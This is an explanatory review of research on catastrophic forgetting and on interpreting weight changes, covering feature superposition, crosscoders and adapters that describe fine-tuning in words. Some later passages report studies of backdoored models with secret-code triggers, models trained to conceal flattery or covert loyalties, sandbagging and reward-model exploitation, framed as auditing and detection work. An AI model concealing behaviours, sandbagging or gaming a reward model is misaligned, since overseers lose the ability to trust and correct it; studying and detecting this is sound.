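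A frozen copy can respond only to image properties that its activations preserve. For example, neither program could recover the earrings from the network's final convolutional layer. Training encourages a classifier to discard details that do not help with its present task, but those details may matter after the next drift.

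## Tracing which internal features are lost

KnowledgeDrift measures forgetting one filter at a time, but a network can spread a single piece of knowledge over many units. Two studies follow such pieces of knowledge while a network learns a sequence of separate tasks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge that has disappeared from a layer from knowledge that later layers can no longer read. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) examines which pieces of knowledge are most at risk. Neither study tests concept drift.

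### Features as directions

An internal feature is a property of the input, such as sunshine or a curved edge, that a network represents inside itself. Both studies assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. The activation of a layer with m units is a list of m numbers, and the assumption is that this list is a weighted sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in the input x, and φ_i is its feature vector. A later layer recovers the feature with a readout vector r_i, chosen so that r_i·a(x) is close to f_i(x). The assumption that each feature has a single direction has exceptions. Masip and colleagues mention the days of the week, which language models represent with more than one direction.

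A layer can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can hold three features with the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each feature's readout is the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's vector, with negative results set to zero. If only the first feature is active, the readouts correctly give 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, the readouts give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is active for only a few inputs.

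### Lost and unreadable features

In a hypothetical electricity price forecaster, one hidden layer has three units and represents two features. The vector for sunshine is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for wind is (0, 1, 0), so a sunny, windy hour produces the activation (1, 1, 0). The next layer measures sunshine by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0, 0), then forecasts 30 euros minus 10 times the result. It correctly forecasts 20 euros for sunny hours and 30 for dark ones.

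The table shows what can happen to sunshine when the network learns something new and the readout stays fixed.

| Change to sunshine | New vector | Activation in a sunny, windy hour | Old readout | Forecast | Readout that would recover sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 20 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Rotates to an unused direction | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 30 | (0, 0, 1) |
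| Fades to a tenth | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 29 | (10, 0, 0) |
| Rotates onto wind | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 30 | None |
| Vanishes | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 30 | None |

After the rotation to an unused direction, the old readout can no longer read sunshine, but the layer still represents it perfectly. If the vector vanishes instead, sunny and dark hours produce the same activation, so this layer no longer contains the information. The forecast is 30 euros in both cases, so comparing outputs would give the same function distance, and a labelled test set would give the same error.

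As with the filters in KnowledgeDrift, the repair depends on whether the feature has become unreadable or has vanished. An unreadable feature needs only a new readout, in this case three numbers that the analyst can fit from a few hours of old labelled data. If the feature has vanished, the analyst has to retrain the earlier layers on old data or restore a snapshot.

Between these extremes, a feature can become harder to read. At a tenth of its length, sunshine needs a readout ten times as long, which also makes any noise in that unit ten times as large. Overlap has a similar effect. Masip and colleagues measure how exclusively a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity,

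C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. The capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and falls as the overlap grows. If sunshine rotates part of the way towards wind, to (0.6, 0.8, 0), its capacity is 1/1.64, or 0.61.

In this example, the readout (1.67, 0, 0) gives exactly 1 for sunshine and 0 for wind, though it adds some noise. So Masip and colleagues are too strict here when they write that a perfect readout exists only for a feature at right angles to all the others. But in a layer with more features than units, no set of readouts can cancel all the overlaps.

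### Which features a new task damages

Masip and colleagues next ask when training on a new task changes old feature vectors. Their toy model takes the true feature strengths as its input, encodes them with the vectors φ_i, and predicts a number with a readout w:

ŷ(x) = w·(f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …).

With half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient update to a feature vector during the new task simplifies to

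Δφ_i = −η E[f_i(x)(ŷ(x) − y(x))] w.

An old feature is safest when the new task never activates it, because f_i(x) is then always zero and the feature's vector does not change. Weight decay removes this protection by shrinking inactive features too. Even if the feature is preserved, outputs can still change through shared weights, as the toy forecaster's did during the dark season.

The damage is greatest when the new task keeps activating an old feature but requires it to have the opposite effect or no effect. Suppose the feature vector φ and the readout w are both (1, 0, 0), the feature always activates at strength 1, and the new task's correct output is always 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and w held fixed, each update halves φ, shrinking it towards zero.

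To test these predictions, Masip and colleagues trained the model on five synthetic tasks in a row, with 100,000 examples per task. The layer had 20 units for 80 features, each of which was absent from 90% of the examples. Each task had its own five readouts. The researchers varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features had the same role in each task. In the table, a loss of 0.2 means performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 20% from its level right after training.

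| Features shared between tasks | Role of shared features in later tasks | Loss with the original readouts | Loss with newly fitted readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 0 | – |
| Half | Unrelated | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All | Unrelated | 0.36 | – |
| All | The same | 0.21 | about 0 |

New readouts removed about half of the loss in two of the settings and nearly all of it in the setting where the features kept their roles. There, the feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so the old readouts, fitted to shorter vectors, gave outputs that were too large.

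The vectors also grew by about 44% when the roles were opposite, yet new readouts could not recover everything. Masip and colleagues attribute this to the new tasks destroying the original arrangement of overlapping features, which had let the readouts cancel interference between them. A longer feature vector therefore does not guarantee that the network has kept the knowledge.

More readouts and more layers both made forgetting worse. With a single readout, the updates don't change a feature vector that is orthogonal to it, but each additional readout leaves fewer directions that are orthogonal to all of them. In deeper versions of the model, even tasks with no features in common caused some forgetting.

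Most online learners share outputs across tasks instead of having a separate readout for each one, and Masip and colleagues show that this adds another source of damage. While a classifier trains on new classes, the correct output for every old class is zero, so the updates push any feature that occurs in the new images away from the old classes' readouts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this push weakens as the network becomes confident that the new images don't belong to the old classes.

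### Following features through a Vision Transformer

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them by learning a dictionary of directions and reconstructing each activation from a few of them. Training a separate autoencoder on each of two snapshots would produce two dictionaries, and someone would then have to match their entries.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by training one dictionary on several snapshots. For each input x, it combines the activations a^t(x) from all snapshots t into one list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each snapshot's activation with a separate decoder:

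f(x) = g(Σ_t W_enc^t a^t(x) + b)

â^t(x) = W_dec^t f(x) + b^t.

The function g keeps only the largest strengths. Column i of W_dec^t is the vector of feature i in snapshot t. If the column for sunshine were (1, 0, 0) on Monday, then (0, 0, 1) on Friday would mean that the feature had rotated, and (0.1, 0, 0) would mean that it had faded.

Masip and colleagues applied this to a small Vision Transformer, an image classifier that divides each picture into patches. The model had six layers and represented each patch with 128 numbers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 in five tasks: dogs and trucks, cats and cars, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and aeroplanes and ships. They gave each task its own final layer and made 100 passes through its data.

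After the last task, they trained crosscoders with 192 entries on the five snapshots, using the training images from all the tasks. The crosscoders could use only six entries to represent each activation. For each task, they selected the five features that best predicted the correct label and that the task's final layer relied on most. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The overlap between features stayed fairly stable, but the vectors of a task's important features grew while the network trained on that task and mostly shrank afterwards, which suggests that the features faded.

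To check whether rotation was also responsible, Masip and colleagues built a new final layer for each old task from the current vectors of its important features, weighted by their original importance. If the features had just rotated, this layer should have restored the lost accuracy. It did so only for the dogs and trucks task, which shares features with cats and cars, and helped very little with the others. The researchers conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment.

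The test doesn't show that the information was gone, because the rebuilt layer doesn't correct for shorter vectors. If a feature had faded to a tenth of its length, its weight in the new layer would also be a tenth of what it was, so its effect on the output would drop to a hundredth. A readout with larger weights might still have recovered it. Training a new final layer on labelled images from the old task, as in the toy model, would be a more direct test.

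The results also depended on the layer and the type of task. Earlier layers gained capacity as training continued, which contradicts previous reports that they stay stable. A feature that seems to represent flat ground appeared in both a middle layer and the final one, so knowledge that fades from one layer may survive in another. When all ten classes shared a single final layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more. Masip and colleagues call these findings preliminary because the experiments were small.

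### Overlap is most dangerous for weak features

Under superposition, an update to one feature can disturb others that point in similar directions. Wasilewski and colleagues tested whether this makes forgetting inevitable, using data whose true features they had chosen.

A fixed random network, the generator, turns a list of feature strengths into a signal, and another fixed rule assigns the class. A trainable encoder compresses the signal, and a classifier predicts the class from the compressed version. Two variants of the experiment used 50 features, signals of 2,000 numbers and 25 classes, and the encoder compressed each signal to nine or five numbers. The tasks arrived in sequence, each with its own set of features, and the network replayed stored examples from earlier tasks throughout.

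Because the features are known, the experimenters need no dictionary. They send a signal containing only feature i through the encoder and call the result w_i. Its length is the feature's representation strength, and its overlap adds up how far the other features point in the same direction:

R_i = ‖w_i‖

S_i = Σ_{j≠i} (w_j·w_i / R_i)².

They then used SINDy, a method that searches for a short equation to predict a rate of change. The equation related the change in a feature's strength to its current strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared.

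Sparser features overlapped more, as expected from the example with three features in two units. Overlap generally grew over time but dipped briefly at the start of each task. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost strength fastest, especially soon after they first appeared. Strong features kept most of their strength even when they overlapped with many others.

This fits the capacity measure in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. Substituting R and S into that formula gives

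C_i = R_i² / (R_i² + S_i).

With an overlap of 0.64, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.86, while one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.28. The same overlap therefore reduces the weaker feature's readability much more.

Sparser tasks also used more directions in the compressed layer, although their individual features overlapped. Wasilewski and colleagues measured the number of directions with the effective rank, which estimates how many carry a substantial part of a set of activations.

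The researchers acknowledge several limits. They assumed that all features were equally sparse, whereas in real data some are common and others rare. No two tasks shared a feature, so their setup excluded the conflicts that caused the most forgetting in the other study's toy model. The equation could contain only polynomial terms, and SINDy selected different terms in different runs, although the direction of the main effects was stable.

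Wasilewski and colleagues did not establish a link between representation strength and task accuracy, which is the most important limit for monitoring. Masip and colleagues' experiment with opposite roles gives a reason not to assume one, since its feature vectors became longer while performance fell. An analyst could use weak, overlapping features as a warning sign, but would still have to test whether the network had forgotten anything.

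### Hidden knowledge in language models

Researchers have also found that a language model's outputs can change long before the underlying knowledge disappears. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable expressions for each symbol, then continued training it on sequences that used only half of those expressions.

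The model soon stopped producing the deleted expressions. But when one appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the others and predicted the continuation correctly. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

Halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the outputs changed, but quadrupled the number before the internal representations did. Luo and colleagues attribute the change in outputs to a consistent push from the new data, and the decay of the representations to accumulated noise. Total movement grows in proportion to the number of steps when the steps share a direction, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when they are random, because random steps partly cancel. If this holds for online learners, a smaller learning rate would protect internal features more than outputs.

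The same order appeared in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped generating French after far fewer than 100 updates, while its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French at once when French training resumed before this deterioration, but relearned it much less well when training resumed afterwards.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about invented people, then only on facts about new people, with answers drawn from only part of the vocabulary. Recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on old facts, and then declined slowly.

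The collapse came from a shift that moved the internal representations of all these old facts in the same direction. The representations hardly moved relative to each other, but the shift favoured the new answers. Subtracting its effect from the model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. As the model learned the individual new facts, the shift began to interfere with them, so training partly reversed it and the recovery began.

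The researchers tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They compared its weights before and after training on new facts, then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of them. A model may therefore still contain the old facts even if its recall does not recover by itself.

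A common shift could also make the strength and overlap measures of Wasilewski and colleagues misleading. Adding the same large vector to every w_i makes all the features longer and more similar in direction, but does not change the differences between them.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in the readout itself. A language model's readout has one row of weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Early in its training, the language model Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers applied the finished model's readout to the early model's internal activation, it scored "are" above "is". The early model already represented the plural subject, but its own readout did not yet express it.

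Swapping readouts in this way could also help diagnose forgetting. If a snapshot's readout still gives the correct answer from the current network's activations, the error comes from the current readout. If it fails, the activations have changed, and the analyst has to fit a new readout to find out whether they still contain the information.

### Using internal features as a monitor

The crosscoder study describes forgetting after the fact. Masip and colleagues saved a snapshot after every task, kept the images from all five tasks and trained the crosscoders at the end. They also needed old labels to decide which features had mattered. An analyst with all of this could calculate the forgetting score with far less work, so a crosscoder is worthwhile only for finding out what kind of loss occurred.

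In a continuing stream, each new snapshot would require more training. One option, which none of these studies tests, would be to keep the existing feature strengths for a set of reference inputs and fit only a new decoder to the current network's activations. This is an ordinary regression, and the features would keep their identities, but it would miss any feature the network had learned since the dictionary was trained.

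He and colleagues avoid storing inputs by fitting a crosscoder to the readout's weights instead of to activations. The crosscoder explained 81% to 92% of the variation in these weights across 32 checkpoints of each of four language models. It can show how the readout changed, but not whether earlier layers still represent a feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses activations, comparing two or three checkpoints at a time and measuring how much each feature contributes to correct answers at each checkpoint. Both papers study how a language model acquires features during its initial training, not how a deployed network loses them.

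Dictionaries can also be wrong. Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, and a dictionary may split one feature into several or merge a feature into a broader one. If Monday's dictionary contained "sunshine" and Tuesday's contained "summer sunshine" and "winter sunshine", the "sunshine" feature would seem to have disappeared even if the network had not changed. Crosscoder training also penalises long feature vectors, so it might shrink a feature's vector to zero for a snapshot that still uses the feature slightly. Masip and colleagues have not tested how much their conclusions depend on the particular crosscoder. An analyst could train several crosscoders with different seeds and trust only the changes that appear in all of them.

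Even a reliably detected loss of a feature may not be harmful forgetting. The most important feature for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to the background, and other important features seemed to detect asphalt or grass. These features help on CIFAR-10 because trucks tend to stand on roads, but a network that stopped relying on them might classify a dog on a road more accurately.

Masip and colleagues suggest training dictionaries alongside the network, so that the network can protect important features as it learns. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, cite their study and implement part of this idea. After each task they train a new sparse autoencoder on stored images, use it to find the directions in which its features are most sensitive, and penalise later changes in those directions. *SAE-FD*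 (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to counter forgetting in language models.

Protecting features was not enough by itself. On CIFAR-100 with a pretrained Vision Transformer, Faber and colleagues' penalty alone gave a final accuracy of 27.6%. Adding replay of old labelled images raised it to 72.3%, and also keeping the penalties from all earlier tasks raised it to 76.0%. The classifier needed old examples to keep its readout up to date, even while the penalty held its features in place. Faber and colleagues do not claim that the protected directions correspond to recognisable concepts, so an analyst could not use their method to identify what the network had kept.

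When an analyst already has some old labelled inputs, fitting a new readout is a better first step than training a crosscoder. If the new readout restores the old performance, the network still holds the information, and the new readout may be the only repair needed. If it does not, a crosscoder can help locate the features that have faded or begun to overlap, and comparing several layers can show whether an earlier one still represents them.

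## Describing in words what an update changed

A crosscoder can show that an internal feature has faded, but an analyst still has to work out what the feature represented and how its loss affects the network's answers. If the network is a language model, the analyst can try prompting it to describe the change. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe in plain language how fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small, specialised dataset) had changed them.

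### Questions about a weight difference

Let M be the original model's weights and M′ its weights after fine-tuning. The weight difference is d = M′ − M. For the toy electricity forecaster, updates during the dark season changed the weights (a, b) from (20, 0) to (30, 0), so d is (10, 0). For a language model, d can contain billions of numbers.

Goel and colleagues define a task called WeightDiffQA, which is to take two models, M and M + d, and correctly answer a question about how they differ. Both the question and the answer are in ordinary language. The I-Net, an earlier attempt to read weights with a second network, could output only a polynomial or a tree.

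Most interpretations of a weight difference are hard to grade because nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a description first and then fine-tuning a model to fit it. Describing an update also doesn't require access to the fine-tuning data, which may be secret or too large to read.

### One adapter for thousands of changes

The method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

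1. Choose a question q, such as which topic the model was trained on, and an answer y_i, such as Harry Potter.
2. Instruct an existing language model to behave like a fan of that topic, and collect its replies to a set of prompts.
3. Fine-tune a copy of M on the replies. This gives a weight difference d_i with a known description.
4. Repeat with thousands of other answers.
5. Train a single adapter A, which is another set of weight changes, so that every model M + d_i + A answers q with y_i.

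The last step minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i log P(y_i | q; M + d_i + A),

where P is the probability that the combined model gives to the correct answer. Only A changes during this step. The same A has to work for every model although the correct answers differ, so the answer for a new model has to come from its own weight difference. To examine that model, the analyst adds A and asks the question.

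Most of the weight differences, and A itself, are LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, these are a single column and a single row, so 2,000 numbers can describe a change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. Higher ranks allow more complicated changes.

Adding A to the updated model gives the same network as adding d to an interpreter, because the order of addition does not matter:

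(M + d) + A = (M + A) + d.

On the left, A enables a fine-tuned model to describe itself. On the right, M + A is a general interpreter that receives its input when d is added to its weights. The researchers chose this design because M can already use changes to its own weights, so d needs no separate encoding.

Because the network is nonlinear, adding weights together does not generally add their effects on the output. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that A could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. The combined model also has no separate access to M, so it cannot directly compare its present behaviour with the original.

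### Finding a hidden topic

The first experiment used 4,760 weight differences of rank 1. Each one made a model bring up a particular topic, but only when a message began with a secret code. One model, for example, mentioned the NBA if the code began with 432. For messages with a wrong code or no code, training penalised the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, so the model behaved normally.

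The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these differences and tested it on the other 100. They used five models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with one to eight billion weights. Another language model, o4-mini, scored each answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 (little relation) to 5 (nearly identical).

For comparison, they questioned the fine-tuned models without an adapter and had o4-mini guess the topic from the replies. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

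| Method | Uses the secret code? | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | No | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Twenty general questions | No | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| One direct question | Yes | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| Twenty general questions | Yes | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter | No | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well without the code as twenty fixed questions did with the code. Goel and colleagues let an agent built on GPT-5.1 query both the original and the fine-tuned model up to 20 times. The agent did worse than the twenty fixed questions, and raising the limit to 100 queries for Qwen3-4B did not help much.

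A description based on the weights could therefore, in principle, include forgetting that comparing snapshots on the wrong reference inputs would miss.

The adapter needed many examples. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 after training on 72 weight differences and 4.49 after training on 582. Training on more than about 1,200 brought little further improvement. The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, scored 4.14 with the full training set, and 16 of its 100 answers received the lowest score.

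### Summarising new knowledge

The second experiment tested whether the adapter could recover whole sentences. Each weight difference came from fine-tuning a model on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without repeating it. After training on 8,760 such differences, the adapter had to recover the headlines behind another 100 differences.

The method scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned models twenty direct questions about their training scored 1.98 and 2.25. A much simpler method, in which each model wrote a news story and o4-mini summarised it, came closer, with 3.65 and 4.11. But this simpler method used the exact fine-tuning prompt, which an outside analyst might not know.

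### Changes unlike the training examples

The topic adapter worked well on some unfamiliar fine-tunes. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 4.66 when an invisible character at the start of the message replaced the code, and 4.58 when that character could appear anywhere. It also worked on weight differences with ranks up to 64.

Results were less consistent when fine-tuning had changed all the weights freely, as ordinary online learning does. The adapter scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43 of 100 answers received the lowest score. Twenty questions with the code still scored 4.53 on those Qwen models, so the models had learned their topics.

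Neither adapter generalised to the other kind of change. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a training set that was too small and too uniform.

The method also failed to find the secret codes. When the researchers trained a new adapter to name the code instead of the topic, it was wrong for all 100 test models in each of the five families and sizes. They suspect that naming a topic only requires producing some version of the behaviour, while naming its trigger requires running a detection process backwards, though they say this is partly speculation. The failure matters for monitoring because an analyst needs to know the conditions under which a change applies. For example, "forecasts for sunny hours rose by 10 euros" is much more useful than "forecasts rose by 10 euros".

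Later work has reduced some of these limits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) used larger models, mainly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and several categories of behaviour. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to conceal behaviours such as flattery or covert political loyalties. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. They had not trained the adapter on models like these, so it generalised much further than the 2025 adapters.

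*LoRAcles* describes language models that take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input. These models are the first tool with non-trivial success at naming triggers, provided the trigger has a meaning. But they tend to invent descriptions and mention only the most prominent changes.

Models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may also be unusually easy to describe. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such training strongly biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. A network that learns from a mixed data stream may not carry such clear traces.

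### Fluent but false descriptions

A language model can write a convincing description of a change that never happened. In one of the news tests, the headline was about officials who moved money from library renovation to road repairs. The adapter answered that officials had delayed road repairs after funds were redirected. This answer got the direction of the change wrong but still scored 3 out of 5. In another case, the adapter described a campaign to remove armed officers from schools as a campaign to remove school uniforms.

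Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. This improved accuracy, but the adapter still often described behaviours from its training set that were absent, especially when they applied it to the original model, for which d is zero. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged described the behaviour, as did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag.

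Some of the words in a description may come from the interpreter's general knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examined a general-purpose language model that was not specially trained to read weights. When the model named a network's classes, the names seemed to come largely from its knowledge of public datasets, and only the structure came from the network.

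An electricity forecaster outputs only prices, so describing its updates in words would require an external interpreter. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one for toy networks of about 2,000 weights. It reads a network's raw weights, without an earlier version for comparison, and gives short answers to questions about anomalies. It detected 94% of networks with one type of hidden trigger but also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one update in 100 were faulty, a monitor with these rates would raise about 21 false alarms for every correct one.

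### Many small updates instead of one

None of these studies follows a model through a stream of updates or tests whether a verbal description can reveal catastrophic forgetting. So the adapter method is not a forgetting detector, although researchers could try to develop it into one.

An online learner makes thousands of tiny weight changes, and describing each one would be pointless. An analyst can instead describe their sum, which is the current weights minus those of an old snapshot. But the sum contains only the net change, so if the network forgot something in January and relearned it in March, a description of the whole quarter could omit both events.

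A description of a longer interval has to cover more changes. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a model that had learned 52 related habits for exploiting biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, the adapter's descriptions covered 16 of the habits but never their common aim.

Shorter intervals raise a different problem because the adapter learned to describe changes to M, but last week's updates changed a network that had already moved away from M. One remedy is to train a new adapter for each new reference snapshot. Based on the times and prices Goel and colleagues report, creating the 4,660 training differences for Qwen3-4B took about 38 hours on one GPU and cost about $75, excluding the training of the adapter itself. That would be practical once a month but not after every update.

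The adapter would also have to handle updates of different sizes. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that the original method is fragile when test models differ in their fine-tuning settings, such as LoRA rank. They improved it by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the adapter to report both changes. On AuditBench, this raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

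Averaging two models, like training on a stream, combines several changes in one network. But the two models learned separately from the same starting point, so neither could overwrite what the other had learned, whereas a later update in a stream can overwrite what the network learned earlier.

### Reporting what was lost

In the topic and news experiments, every correct answer names something the model gained. The adapter can bring out and name the behaviour that a new topic adds, but a lost ability may leave no comparable behaviour. Training an adapter to report lost abilities would therefore require weight differences from updates where the lost abilities are known.

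Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closest to describing in words what an update changed. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, not necessarily trained with safety in mind. They gave these models and the originals 1,523 safety test prompts, then measured how much compliance with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories. A rise in compliance means the model has lost some of its tendency to refuse.

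The researchers trained adapters to report these measured changes. They also designed a new adapter that receives the original weights' output and the contribution of fine-tuning separately at each layer, so that it can compare the two, a comparison the first method lacked.

The hardest test used new models and new categories, with three possible answers (safer, unchanged or riskier). The new adapter was correct 56.3% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 51.9% on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A simple classifier that reads the model's activations did worse than the adapter here, but better on average for new categories in familiar models. Yoshida and colleagues concede that adapters show no clear practical advantage for classification alone, although only the adapters can write a detailed report.

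The same procedure could supply training data for describing forgetting. Researchers could train copies of a model on narrow data streams, test each copy on old material before and after, and describe the measured losses in words.

Even a correct description of a change would not show whether it was forgetting or adaptation, because the toy forecaster's d is (10, 0) in both cases.

### Testing a description

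An analyst can check a description by turning it into a prediction about outputs. If the interpreter's description is that the network no longer lowers its forecast for sunny hours, the analyst can run both snapshots on stored sunny hours and compare their forecasts. The analyst can also apply the adapter to the original model and to snapshots from a stable period. If a claim appears just as often in those descriptions, it is not evidence of a new change.

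These checks can expose false statements but not omissions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for describing how models differ, one using a language model and the other a sparse autoencoder. In one case, fine-tuning had made a model assume that its user was female. Both methods found real side effects of the fine-tuning, but neither found that assumption. Their descriptions would have passed a check against the models' outputs despite omitting the change the experimenters had made on purpose.
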